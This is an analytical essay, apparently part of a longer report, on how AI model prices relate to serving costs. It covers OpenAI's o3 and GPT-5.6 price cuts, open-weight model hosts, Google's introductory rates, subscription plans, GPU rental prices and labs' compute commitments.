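The cleanest test is an unchanged model whose price changes. On June 10, 2025, OpenAI cut the price of its reasoning model o3 by 80%, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro* (edwinarbus, 2025), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, credited improvements to the software that serves the model and described o3 as the "same exact model." Customers suspected that OpenAI had reduced the model's numerical precision to save money. Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, denied this in a comment quoted by Willison (2025), saying the weights were the same and that OpenAI would have given a changed model a new name.

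The size of the saving is unknown, but it cannot exceed the original cost. The table uses the input price and three margins that OpenAI might have earned before the cut.

**What the cut to o3 implies, per million input tokens**

| Margin before the cut | Cost before the cut | Fall in cost needed to break even at $2 | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.00 | 60% | $5.00 |
| 75% | $2.50 | 20% | $2.50 |
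| 90% | $1.00 | None | $1.00 |

The price fell by $8. Unless OpenAI's margin on o3 had been below 20%, the cost fell by less than $8, so OpenAI gave up some profit on each token. Pass-through was therefore probably well above 100%. The cut could still have been good business if customers bought far more tokens at the lower price, as in the constant-elasticity case.

Competition may also explain the cut. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro performed nearly as well as o3 at a quarter of the price, according to Neowin's *OpenAI slashes o3 price by 80% in direct challenge to Gemini* (2025). Google charged $1.25 for input and $10 for output on shorter prompts (Willison, 2025), so the cut brought o3's price close to Gemini's. Better software probably made the new price affordable, while competition from Gemini gave OpenAI a reason to offer it. OpenAI's reported margin on paying users was about 70% that October,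 so it was not selling at a loss overall after the cut.

OpenAI repriced existing models again in the summer of 2026. New rates for GPT-5.6, which came in three sizes, took effect on July 30, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that this was three weeks after the launch. The largest model, Sol, kept its price until August 21. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Sol's lower rate as promotional and available at least through November 21.

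**OpenAI's price cuts to GPT-5.6, in dollars per million tokens**

| Model | Old input and output prices | New input and output prices | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, the smallest | 1.00 and 6.00 | 0.20 and 1.20 | 80% |
| Terra | 2.50 and 15.00 | 2.00 and 12.00 | 20% |
| Sol, the largest | 5.00 and 30.00 | 4.00 and 20.00 | 20% on input, 33% on output |

This time OpenAI quantified its savings. It said that improvements to the low-level programs that run on its chips, some of them written by GPT-5.6 itself, had reduced serving costs by 20% (quoted in Willison, 2026). That saving would explain Terra's price cut with no change in its percentage margin, but it cannot explain Luna's. If Luna had earned a 75% margin, a million input tokens would have cost 25 cents to serve before the saving and 20 cents after it, leaving no margin at the new price of 20 cents.

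Luna may have benefited from other savings too. In June, The Information's *Anthropic’s Invasion of Slack, OpenAI Cuts Inference Costs in Half* (2026) reported optimisations that had cut OpenAI's inference costs by more than half. OpenAI probably knew about these savings when it set Luna's launch price in July. If it had not allowed for them in that price, the two savings together would have lowered the cost from 25 cents to 10 and left a 50% margin.

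The uneven cuts are more consistent with differences in competition than with a cost saving shared across models. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic face pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which compete most directly with small models. Before the cut, Luna's input price matched that of Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheapest model. Afterwards, it was a fifth of Haiku's and slightly below that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. By late November, Anthropic was charging half Luna's new input price for Haiku 5.5, at least for prompts up to 100,000 tokens.

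Anthropic made two smaller changes of this kind. It launched Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026 at an introductory $2 for input and $10 for output, and planned to raise these prices to $3 and $15 on September 1. It cancelled the increase on August 10, according to oaoage. In October, it halved the price of cached input on Sonnet 5.5 to 10 cents. This would lower the cost of the 2-million-token coding session described earlier from $1.34 to $1.16, a 13% reduction that doesn't show in the main input and output prices.

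### One open-weight model, many hosts

Open-weight models have attracted many sellers. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 inference providers on OpenRouter in late 2024 and 90 a year later. At least ten hosts offered each of 14 open-weight models. Hosts of the same model run the same parameters and did not pay to train it, so in theory their prices should stay close to the cost of serving it and fall as that cost falls.

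The evidence only partly fits the idea that price cuts follow cost declines. Hosts of open-weight models change their prices about three times as often as sellers of closed models, and most of the open-weight changes are cuts. The gap is wider for heavily used models. When models are weighted by tokens, the weekly chance of a price change is 10.5% for open-weight models and 0.9% for closed ones.

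But hosts still charge different prices for the same model. For some open-weight models, the standard deviation of the price across hosts was as much as 1.7 times the average. Faster hosts charged more, as expected from the trade-off between speed and batch size, but speed explained only part of the spread. Prices for closed models barely varied across hosts, probably because the developers set them in contracts with each host.

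The lowest price from a reliable host is therefore a better guide to cost than the average price, though it can still include a substantial margin. In the earlier estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, Doubleword's price for an immediate answer was two to five times the cost of the chips at ordinary speeds, even if the host rented them at the retail rate and left them idle half the time.

Demirer and colleagues also measured how strongly customers respond to price differences between hosts. They used 32,539 daily observations of open-weight models, comparing hosts of the same model on the same day and adjusting for lasting differences between hosts. A 1% lower price went with about 1.11% more use. When they didn't adjust for differences in quality between models, the figure was 0.55%.

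If 1.11 were the true elasticity each host faced, hosts would be far from perfect competition. The constant-elasticity formula gives a profit-maximising price of:

*c × 1.11 ÷ (1.11 − 1) ≈ 10c*

A price of ten times the cost is hard to believe for a product with so many sellers. The estimate has a standard error of 0.22, so an elasticity of 1.5, which implies a price of three times the cost, is also compatible with the data. The method also captures only day-to-day responses, and a customer may take weeks to notice a cheaper host and move. Some of the measured response comes from OpenRouter's software, which can choose the host for the customer and favours cheap ones.

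Demirer and colleagues reason that the elasticity for the whole market must be lower than 1.11, because customers switch between hosts more readily than they start using AI for new work. They conclude that price cuts probably do not raise total spending in the short run, but might do so over years.

### How far open-weight models limit other prices

Open-weight models limit what OpenAI or Anthropic can charge, because a customer will pay no more for a closed model than the price of an open one plus whatever the difference between them is worth. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed ones with the same score on Artificial Analysis' index of ability. The estimate ranged from 85% to 91%, depending on how they fitted the data on 152 models.

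Despite that gap, open-weight models supplied only about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter in December 2025, down from 45% in August. Either the index doesn't measure some differences that customers care about, or customers value reliability, support or a familiar name.

Small differences in quality can justify a large premium when a person's time is at stake. The 2-million-token session costs $2.33 on Claude Opus 5.5 and 27 cents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, if both use the same number of tokens. For a programmer who costs $120 an hour, the more expensive model pays for itself if it saves just over one minute:

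*($2.33 − $0.27) ÷ $120 × 60 ≈ 1 minute*

The most a provider can charge is much lower for simple bulk work, where nobody is waiting for the result and several models do the job equally well. Customers on OpenRouter paid an average of 17 cents per million input tokens for translation and $1.40 for search-engine optimisation. Competition from open-weight models should therefore hold down the price of a model like Luna more than the price of a flagship.

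### Flagship prices since 2023

Prices of the leading models have both fallen and risen. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023, $10 for GPT-4 Turbo that November, $5 for GPT-4o in May 2024 and $2 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. The price fell to $1.25 with GPT-5 in August 2025. *The Unsustainable Subsidy*, by the investor Tunguz (2026), lists GPT-5.5 at $5 in May 2026. OpenAI later charged $10 for GPT-6 Astra and then $8 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

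**Input prices of successive models, in dollars per million tokens**

| Product line | Earlier model | Model in between | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, flagship | 30.00 (GPT-4, March 2023) | 1.25 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 8.00 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Anthropic, Opus | 15.00 (Opus 4, June 2025) | 5.00 (Opus 4.7, May 2026) | 4.00 (Opus 5.5) |
| Anthropic, most expensive line | 15.00 (Opus 4, June 2025) | 10.00 (Fable 5, August 2026) | 8.00 (Fable 5.2) |
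| Google, largest models | 1.25 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025) | 2.00 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, May 2026) | 4.00 (Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon) |
| Google, Flash | 0.10 (Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025) | 1.50 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 0.75 (Gemini 3.8 Flash, until December 31) |

OpenAI's flagship price fell 24-fold in less than two and a half years and then rose more than sixfold. These figures exaggerate the swing because they count GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as flagships, though they were not always the most capable models OpenAI sold. OpenAI charged $15 for its first reasoning model, o1, in late 2024, and $10 for o3 when GPT-4.1 cost $2. If the reasoning models are counted instead, the price fell later, from $15 to $1.25, before the same rise.

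Anthropic's Opus became 73% cheaper in about a year and a half. During that time, Anthropic introduced the Fable line above it, so a customer who always bought the most capable Claude on general sale saved only 47%. Outlook Business' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Sol prices for developers* shows that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 5 in August 2026. In the autumn, OpenAI similarly introduced Astra above Sol, which had been the top model of the previous generation, GPT-5.6. GPT-6.2 Sol now costs $2 for input, half its predecessor's price after the August cut, and Astra costs $8.

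Google's Flash models, by contrast, became more expensive. The input price rose from 10 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 30 cents for 2.5 Flash, the price ModelCompare (2026) lists, and then to $1.50 for 3.5 Flash. Customers also got a much better model. CloudZero's *Gemini pricing* (2026) reports that 3.5 Flash beat the older and more expensive 3.1 Pro on coding tests. Google also sells smaller Flash-Lite models for work that customers once gave to Flash, and recent versions cost 25 to 30 cents. A customer who moved from 2.0 Flash to the newest Flash-Lite would pay three times the old input price, compared with 15 times for 3.5 Flash.

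Tunguz attributes the price changes to how much cash the companies had. In his account, they cut prices when money was plentiful and market share mattered, and raised them when money was tight. He argued in May 2026 that all three companies were in the second phase. Events since then have only partly supported him. Google raised its rates, and OpenAI and Anthropic each introduced or kept an expensive top tier. But OpenAI also cut the prices of all three GPT-5.6 models that summer, and Anthropic cancelled a planned increase.

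These sequences don't measure pass-through, because each step compares two different products. They do show that a customer who always wants the latest flagship should not expect its price per token to fall steadily. That customer may still pay less for a given task, since a newer model can need fewer tokens.

### Google's scheduled increases

On December 1, 2026, Google doubled what customers pay for its Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon models, from $2 to $4 for input and from $10 to $20 for output. Google Cloud's price page lists the lower rates as promotional through November 30. Google Cloud provided them by crediting back half of what a customer spent, so the standard price was $4 and $20 all along. *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google had announced the increase at launch. Google unveiled Argon on October 1, so its introductory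 rate lasted two months.

Argon's prices for cached input and the discounted batch service also doubled, so customers could not avoid the increase by changing how they sent their requests. They could switch to Gemini 4 Neon, whose price stayed at $3 and $15. Neon cost 50% more than Argon in November and now costs 25% less.

The next increase comes on January 1, 2027, when prices for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash rise from 75 cents to $1.50 for input and from $3.75 to $7.50 for output, according to Google's developer price page. Google Cloud lists the same change for a third model, 3.7 Flash, and again describes the current rates as introductory. The new output price will still be below the $9 that Google charges for the older 3.5 Flash.

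From January 12, Google Cloud will also charge for writing text to the cache on some Gemini 4 models, a change that isn't explained by an introductory rate ending. On Neon, the rate is $3.75 per million tokens, 1.25 times the normal input price, which is the same ratio Anthropic uses for its five-minute cache. If that rate replaces the normal input charge, the 2-million-token coding session will cost about 10 cents (6%) more on Neon, although the listed input and output prices have not changed.

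The end of an introductory rate is weak evidence about costs. Google's serving costs surely did not double on December 1, when its introductory rate ended. A low launch price can bring in customers who then find it inconvenient to leave, and the seller can decide later whether to keep the price. In 2026, Anthropic made Sonnet 5's introductory rate permanent, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with a cheaper Sol model by the time the earlier model's promotion could end, and Google raised its rates as planned. A buyer should budget for the announced standard price and treat anything lower as temporary.

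### What price cuts cost Anthropic

Anthropic's accounts give a rare view of what customers paid after discounts. In the filing quoted by Nolan, Anthropic said that lower prices on new model versions, together with contractual discounts, had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion. Without the reductions and with the same usage, it would have grown by $6.0 billion:

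*0.6 ÷ (16.96 + 0.6) ≈ 3.4%*

Customers therefore paid about 3.4% less than the same usage would have cost at the earlier prices. If that happened every quarter, prices would fall 13% a year. The full effect of the cuts is probably larger, because any that took effect partway through the quarter reduced revenue for only part of it. The 3.4% also seems to leave out savings from switching to a smaller model or using fewer tokens. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a fixed level of ability was falling much faster, by 47% a quarter, which suggests that customers get most of that decline by changing models.

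Anthropic cut its prices in the same quarter that it rented expensive short-term compute. Prices based on the cost of that extra capacity should have risen. Pressure from OpenAI is a more likely explanation for the cuts than lower costs. The cuts also do not fit the simple theory of a shortage, in which the price rises until demand matches supply. Anthropic instead rationed some of its capacity through usage limits on subscriptions.

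### Subscription prices

The standard subscription has cost about $20 a month since OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Plus in 2023. If inflation was 3% a year, $20 at the end of 2026 was worth about $18 in early-2023 dollars, so the real price fell by about a tenth. The cost of serving the same amount of use fell far more.

The changes have been to plans priced above and below the $20 plan. OpenAI added Go at $8, and Google cut AI Plus by 38% in June 2026, from $7.99 to $4.99. OpenAI also cut the price of a ChatGPT Business seat with annual billing from $25 to $20 in April 2026, according to oaoage. CloudZero reports that Google AI Ultra dropped from $249.99 to $99.99. Google now sells two versions of Ultra, so part of that drop may reflect a smaller plan, and the version at about $200 may be a fairer comparison.

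A company may offer a cheap plan to pass on lower costs or to charge different customers different amounts. Someone who would never pay $20 may pay $5, and the company gains as long as serving that extra subscriber costs less than $5. Few $20 subscribers will switch to the cheap plan if it leaves out something they need. Google's price cut to AI Plus would make sense for this reason even if its costs had not changed.

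Companies can pass savings on to existing subscribers by including more use at the same price. The technology site Noqta (2026) reports that ChatGPT subscription prices stayed the same after the July price cuts to GPT-5.6, but Luna and Terra used fewer credits, so the same weekly allowance covered more requests. If the credits used per Luna request fell in proportion to its API price, a subscriber could send it five times as many requests. Cursor also increased the usage included in its standard Teams seat in June 2026 without changing the price.

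Companies can also remove value from a subscription without changing its price. In June 2026, Google stopped letting AI Pro and Ultra subscribers use Gemini CLI, its command-line tool for programmers, according to oaoage. OpenAI planned to cut the allowance of its $200 plan, which would have had a similar effect, but cancelled the change. A subscription that has stayed at $20 a month since 2023 can therefore be a large effective price cut for people who use the added capacity and an increase for those who relied on something the company removed.

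### Studies of the whole market

Demirer and colleagues provide the broadest public evidence on these prices. They collected OpenRouter's prices from July 2023 to December 2025 and added usage records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in roughly two years. But customers kept moving to more capable models, so the average price they paid during 2025 stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens.

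OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market, with just under 1% of all inference according to Nagle and Yue (2025) in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. Its customers are mostly app developers, who can compare hosts and switch more easily than a large company with a contract, so prices there may respond faster than elsewhere. The price averages also leave out cache discounts, which make up much of the saving for agents. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to models.

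Du tries to show that prices fall at different speeds in different parts of the market. Du combined the March 2026 prices of 318 models on OpenRouter with 62 earlier prices, collected by hand, and Epoch AI's records of training costs. Prices of economy models halved every 1.10 years (a fall of 47% a year) and those of mid-range models every 1.55 years (36% a year). Flagship prices showed almost no trend, with a steady decline explaining only 3% of their variation.

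Du sorted the models by price, which undermines this comparison. A model counts as a flagship if its input price is above $5, as mid-range between 50 cents and $5, and as economy below that. If a company cuts the price of its best model from $10 to $2, the model becomes mid-range, and the price of the remaining flagships appears not to have fallen. Du also applies the cut-offs inconsistently, since the example of a falling mid-range price starts with GPT-4 at $30. The list prices in the earlier table support the claim that flagship prices have no steady downward trend, but Du's rates depend too much on the cut-offs to be used in a forecast.

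Du also looked for a date when the price trend changed and found May 2024. DeepSeek had just entered the market with a model at 14 cents per million input tokens, and OpenAI released GPT-4o at half the price of GPT-4 Turbo. That timing supports the view that competition triggers price cuts. The statistical evidence for a change in trend is weaker than it appears, because only 16 prices came from before that date and because Du tested many dates and chose the one with the biggest break, which makes a chance result more likely to look significant.

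Only one of the study's estimates resembles a measure of pass-through, and it covers training costs. Among 18 models, a 1% higher training cost was associated with a 0.43% higher price for using the model, which implies a 35% higher price for a model that cost twice as much to train. Du concludes that companies do not fully pass on their training costs. With so few models, though, the data are also compatible with almost no relationship. Models that cost more to train also tend to be better, and customers would pay more for a better model regardless of its training cost.

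Du's comparison of two reasoning models is better evidence about margins. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1. DeepSeek then released its own reasoning model, R1, at 55 cents. Du argues that DeepSeek could not have charged so little if reasoning were inherently as expensive as o1's price suggested. DeepSeek's disclosure supports this argument, because it implied a theoretical margin of 85% at R1's list prices. The disclosure does not reveal OpenAI's costs, which depended on the size of o1.

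Market shares in Du's data are also consistent with growing competition. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% between early 2023 and early 2026. The sum of the squared market shares, a common measure of concentration, fell from 4,558 to 2,086, roughly the change from two equal companies to five. But Demirer and colleagues found values of 3,000 to 5,000 within programming, health and marketing. Programmers choosing a coding model in 2025 therefore had fewer serious alternatives than the market-wide figures imply, and pass-through may be weaker for programming than for general use.

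**Evidence on whether prices follow costs**

| Test | Result | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The same model at a new price | OpenAI cut o3 and GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, probably by more than its costs fell, and Terra by 20%, in line with its stated saving | Strong evidence of large cuts; moderate evidence that competition drove them, because the costs are private |
| One open-weight model, many hosts | Prices change about three times as often as for closed models, mostly downward, but still differ widely between hosts | Moderate; outsiders can estimate the costs, but the price data cover under 1% of the market |
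| Successive flagships | OpenAI's input price fell 24-fold and then rose more than sixfold; Opus fell 73%; Google's Flash line rose | Weak as a measure of pass-through, because each model is a different product; strong evidence against a steady fall in flagship prices |
| Anthropic's revenue | Price cuts and discounts took about 3.4% off third-quarter revenue while extra compute cost more | Moderate; the figure comes from company accounts but covers one quarter |
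| Subscription prices | The standard plan stayed at about $20 while cheaper plans appeared | Weak, because companies change what a plan includes more often than its price |

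## Projecting whether low prices can last

Whether a $20 subscription can stay at that price depends mainly on how fast each subscriber's token use grows and how fast the cost of a token falls.

### When a $20 plan stops paying

If each subscriber uses *g* times as many tokens every year, and the cost of serving a token falls *d*-fold, then after *t* years:

*serving cost per subscriber = today's cost × (g ÷ d)^t*

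Suppose a $20 monthly plan costs $8 a month to serve. If each year use grows fivefold and the cost of a token falls to a third, serving the plan costs $13.30 a month after one year and $22.20 after two. The company starts to lose money on it after about 21 months. If use instead grows threefold each year and the cost of a token falls to a fifth, serving the plan costs $4.80 a month after one year and $2.88 after two.

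The price covers the serving cost for *t* years as long as:

*g ÷ d ≤ (price ÷ today's cost)^(1 ÷ t)*

The price of this plan is 2.5 times its cost, so *g* ÷ *d* can be as high as 1.58 if the price has to last two years, but only 1.20 if it has to last five. The limits are tighter if subscribers also support free users. If a subscriber contributes the $8 estimated earlier for ChatGPT, $12 is left for serving that subscriber, and with *g* = 5 and *d* = 3 the cost exceeds $12 within ten months.

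A usage limit changes the result because it caps *g*. In June 2026, the full allowance of a $20 Claude plan would have cost about $100 to serve at a 75% margin, so a subscriber who cost $8 to serve was using 8% of it. If usage grew fivefold a year, that subscriber would use 40% of the allowance after one year and want twice the allowance after two. If Anthropic kept the allowance at the same number of tokens and the cost per token fell threefold a year, the full allowance would cost $11.11 to serve after two years. Anthropic could then keep the $20 price, but the subscriber would get half the tokens they wanted. A company can nearly always keep a price by limiting what customers get for it, provided they accept the limit, but OpenAI had to abandon its attempt to limit usage in October.

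### Which rate of decline applies

The fast decline applies to a subscriber who is satisfied with today's ability, and its closest estimate is the 4.6-fold yearly fall among the best open-weight models. For a subscriber who always wants the newest model, list prices are a rough guide to how costs change. The input price of Anthropic's Opus line fell from $15 to $4 in a year and a half, or 2.4-fold a year. OpenAI's flagship price has risen since August 2025, which would put *d* below 1 if costs moved with prices.

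**A $20 plan that costs $8 today, after one year of threefold growth in use**

| What the subscriber uses | *d* | Serving cost | Growth in use that would bring the cost to $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheapest model with today's ability | 4.6 | $5.20 | 11.5-fold |
| The newest model, if its cost falls as fast as Opus prices did | 2.4 | $10.00 | 6-fold |
| The newest model, if its cost per token stays the same | 1 | $24.00 | 2.5-fold |

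The 4.6-fold rate is based on the cost of completing a whole test, so it already includes any saving from models that need fewer tokens. If *d* is this rate, *g* should measure growth in the amount of work rather than in tokens. Otherwise, the projection would count that saving twice.

Most subscribers do some of each kind of work, and the expensive kind soon makes up most of the cost. Suppose half of the $8 pays for easy questions, with *d* at 4.6, and half for the newest model, with *d* at 1, while both kinds of use double every year. The total rises to $9.74 after one year and $16.76 after two, when the newest model accounts for 95% of it. Because costs grow by 22% in the first year and 72% in the second, a forecast based only on the first year would be far too low.

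### The price of chip time

The rate *d* also depends on the price of chip time:

*d = fall in chip time per token ÷ rise in the price of chip time*

If better chips, software and models cut the chip time per token by three quarters in a year while the hourly price of a chip rises 30%, *d* is about 3.1.

The price of renting an Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). By then, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before late summer, and some tenants were subletting parts of their clusters. Until late 2025, most people in the industry had expected rents for older chips such as the H100 to fall as better ones arrived.

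Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip-hour prices rose about 30% in the first months of the year and that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. The price increase therefore offsets roughly a year of hardware progress, leaving only the gains from better software and models, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate at about threefold a year.

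Memory was one cause of the increase. SemiAnalysis reports that contract prices for two common types of memory were four to five times as high in early 2026 as a year before. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost, so some data-centre operators delayed or abandoned projects, which made chips scarcer still. AI chips also use faster, more expensive high-bandwidth memory, which makes up 63% of the cost of their components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. *The finances of AI* also puts servers at 60% of the total cost of owning a large AI data centre. If high-bandwidth memory doubled in price and server prices rose in proportion, the cost of ownership would increase by about 38%, or by less if chip makers passed on only the extra dollars.

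Chip rents began to fall in the autumn. Rents for three Nvidia chips fell 9% to 24% from their recent peaks, according to indexes that Ornn compiles from actual rental deals (SpaceX资讯, 2026, *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*). SpaceX, which also rents out data centres, cut the price of small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. The next table compares deal prices with the posted prices in Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026). The H100 deal price is from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

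**Rent for Nvidia chips in autumn 2026, in dollars per chip-hour**

| Chip | Median posted price, November | Price in actual deals | Change from autumn peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.92 | 2.74 (mid-October) | – |
| H200 | 4.61 | 6.53 (late November) | −16% |
| B200 | 7.99 | 9.07 (late November) | −9% |
| B300 | 9.32 | 10.87 (late November) | −24% |

Deal prices were lower than posted prices for the H100 but higher for the other chips, so a forecaster should follow one series over time and never splice two together. Even a single series can be misleading if the chips in it change. In Sarı's index, the median price for the newest group of chips rises from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. But three of the group's four chips became widely available only after the series began, and the $5.45 is the midpoint between AMD's MI300X at $2.92 and the B200 at $7.99. Much of the apparent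 rise therefore comes from better chips joining the group.

Newer chips can be worth their higher rents. The B300 costs about four times as much per hour as the H100 in the deals above. On Li's index of agentic inference, the GB300 scores 25 times as high as the H100 and 1.9 times as high as the B300, so the B300 should do about 13 times as much work as the H100:

*(10.87 ÷ 2.74) ÷ (25 ÷ 1.9) ≈ 0.30*

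A company that moved its agents from H100s to B300s would cut its chip cost for the same work by about 70%, even at scarcity prices. This estimate relies on a modelled index and one type of workload, but it shows how the cost per token can keep falling while the rent for every chip rises.

The companies that need chips most may not benefit from the fall in rental prices. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that clusters of up to about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper while some larger, tightly connected ones were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk has an obvious interest in saying so. If Anthropic could have rented all of its short-term compute for 24% less, in line with the drop in B300 prices, its third-quarter bill would have been about $1.2 billion, or 12%, lower.

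### What a longer contract saves

Much of the difference between chip prices comes from contract length. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared what data-centre companies charge for a megawatt of capacity. The table converts these charges into prices per chip-hour, using SemiAnalysis' figure of 2.12 kilowatts for a GB300. A megawatt can run about 472 of these chips, which provide 4.13 million chip-hours a year.

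**Price of data-centre capacity by length of contract**

| Commitment | Millions of dollars per megawatt-year | Equivalent per GB300-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months | About 40 | $9.68 |
| Three years | Over 20 | Over $4.84 |
| Five years | 9.7 to 18.7 | $2.35 to $4.53 |
| Cost of building, spread over five years | 8.6 to 11.4 | $2.08 to $2.76 |

A customer who reserves chips for a few months pays two to four times as much as one who commits for five years. Part of this gap probably comes from when the contracts were signed and which chips they cover. Still, two AI companies with the same models and software could have very different costs because one reserved its chips early. The cheapest five-year deals are priced close to the cost of building, so their prices can't fall much unless construction or chips get cheaper.

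Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build but only $0.9 billion a year to run, so the price of electricity matters little here too. But a power shortage can still keep rents high by stopping new data centres from opening. SemiAnalysis found that gas turbines and data-centre space had become more expensive, as had chips.

### Bills that come due whatever happens to demand

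A long contract has a low price because the customer takes on the risk. According to Tully, when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, it had $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity and equipment, and it could not cancel 70% of that, or $441 billion. If it paid this evenly over five years, it would owe $88 billion a year, though payments may be larger in later years. By comparison, its compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 came to almost $40 billion at an annual rate.

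To keep the third quarter's ratio of revenue to compute spending, Anthropic would need sales of about $152 billion a year, compared with the $68 billion implied by that quarter. Revenue grew much faster in the first half of 2026 than this target requires, so the target is not far-fetched. If revenue stopped growing, the committed compute alone would cost $20 billion a year more than revenue. The $122 billion Anthropic held in cash and short-term investments would cover that gap for six years, but salaries and other costs would use it up much sooner.

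Some of Anthropic's largest commitments are easier to cancel. From December 2026, once all contracted capacity is running, Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). That is $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic's whole compute bill for the third quarter. But the contract allows cancellation on 90 days' notice after early 2027, and Anthropic executives told analysts that the contract would end by the middle of that year. Musk says Anthropic will probably rent more. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic will not renew its rental of a cluster of about 50,000 H200 chips, which SpaceX is already offering to others at about $5 an hour.

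OpenAI plans to spend heavily on compute relative to its revenue. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Its annualized revenue in September was a little over $40 billion. OpenAI also forecast that its data-centre capacity would grow from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to at least 10 in 2027. At the five-year prices above, 10 gigawatts would cost between $97 billion and $187 billion a year. In 2025, OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing with an average capacity of about 1.25 gigawatts, or roughly $13 billion per gigawatt.

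Fixed commitments can push prices up or down. For example, a company might owe $80 million a month for chips that can process 100 trillion tokens. If it charges $1 per million tokens and sells only 60 trillion, it loses $20 million. The table shows what its revenue would be at other prices if customers respond strongly to price (an elasticity of 1.4) or weakly (0.6).

**Monthly sales of a company with idle chips**

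| Price per million tokens | Trillions of tokens, strong response | Revenue | Trillions of tokens, weak response | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.70 | 100 | $70 million | 75 | $53 million |
| $1.00 | 60 | $60 million | 60 | $60 million |
| $1.30 | 41 | $54 million | 51 | $66 million |

If customers respond strongly to price, the company should cut its price and use its chips at full capacity; if they respond weakly, it should charge more and leave more chips idle. It loses money in every case. The $80 million does not affect which price is best, because the company owes it regardless.

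Customers usually respond more strongly to one company's price than to a market-wide change, because they can move to a rival. Idle chips should therefore lead to price cuts at first. There are signs of spare capacity. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in late 2026, and brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* said that some AI startups had begun to sublet their servers. An owner with idle GB300s gains from any rent above the running cost, which is about 22 cents an hour based on Epoch AI's figures.

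Debt is more likely to raise prices later. A company that has kept prices low to win customers may no longer be able to afford it once it has to repay its lenders. If some sellers go bankrupt, customers will have fewer alternatives. Higher interest rates also make new capacity more expensive. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, pays about 7% on most of its debt, but that buyers of its newer bonds want 15% to 16%. On a five-year loan repaid in equal instalments, going from 7% to 15% raises the yearly payment per $100 borrowed from $24.39 to $29.83, so chips bought entirely on credit would cost 22% more. A year of ordinary progress in software could offset that increase.

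### Two forecasts

The research firm Gartner (2026) predicted in March that by 2030, providers would pay over 90% less than in 2025 to run a model with one trillion parameters. It expects the savings to come from better chips, more efficient model designs, higher chip utilisation, chips built specially for inference, and moving some work onto users' devices. Its forecast costs are much higher for a mix of old and new chips than for the latest chips.

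A 90% fall over five years is only 1.6-fold a year:

*10^(1 ÷ 5) ≈ 1.6*

That is much slower than the 4.6-fold fall at a given ability, mainly because Gartner holds model size constant. Its forecast leaves out the savings from replacing a large old model with a small new one. This makes it a poor guide to what models with today's ability will be priced at in 2030, but more useful for someone who expects the best models to stay large.

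Gartner does not expect customers to receive the whole saving, and it predicts that total spending on inference will rise. According to Gartner, agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot. If the cost of a token fell tenfold and users switched from chat to agents for the same number of tasks, the plan that costs $8 to serve would cost between $4 and $24. Whether a $20 price could last would then depend almost entirely on the type of agent.

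The opposite forecast is that users are about to pay far more. The Point's *The cost of using AI is about to skyrocket* (2026), an opinion article, makes much the same argument as Axios in March and predicts that companies will start charging by use. Its best example is GitHub, which in June 2026 began charging businesses when they use its Copilot coding assistant beyond an agreed allowance, and called the old system "no longer sustainable." Monthly prices stayed the same, so costs rose only for heavy users. The article also says that OpenAI spends about two dollars for each dollar of revenue, but a company-wide loss does not show that OpenAI loses money on running its models for users.

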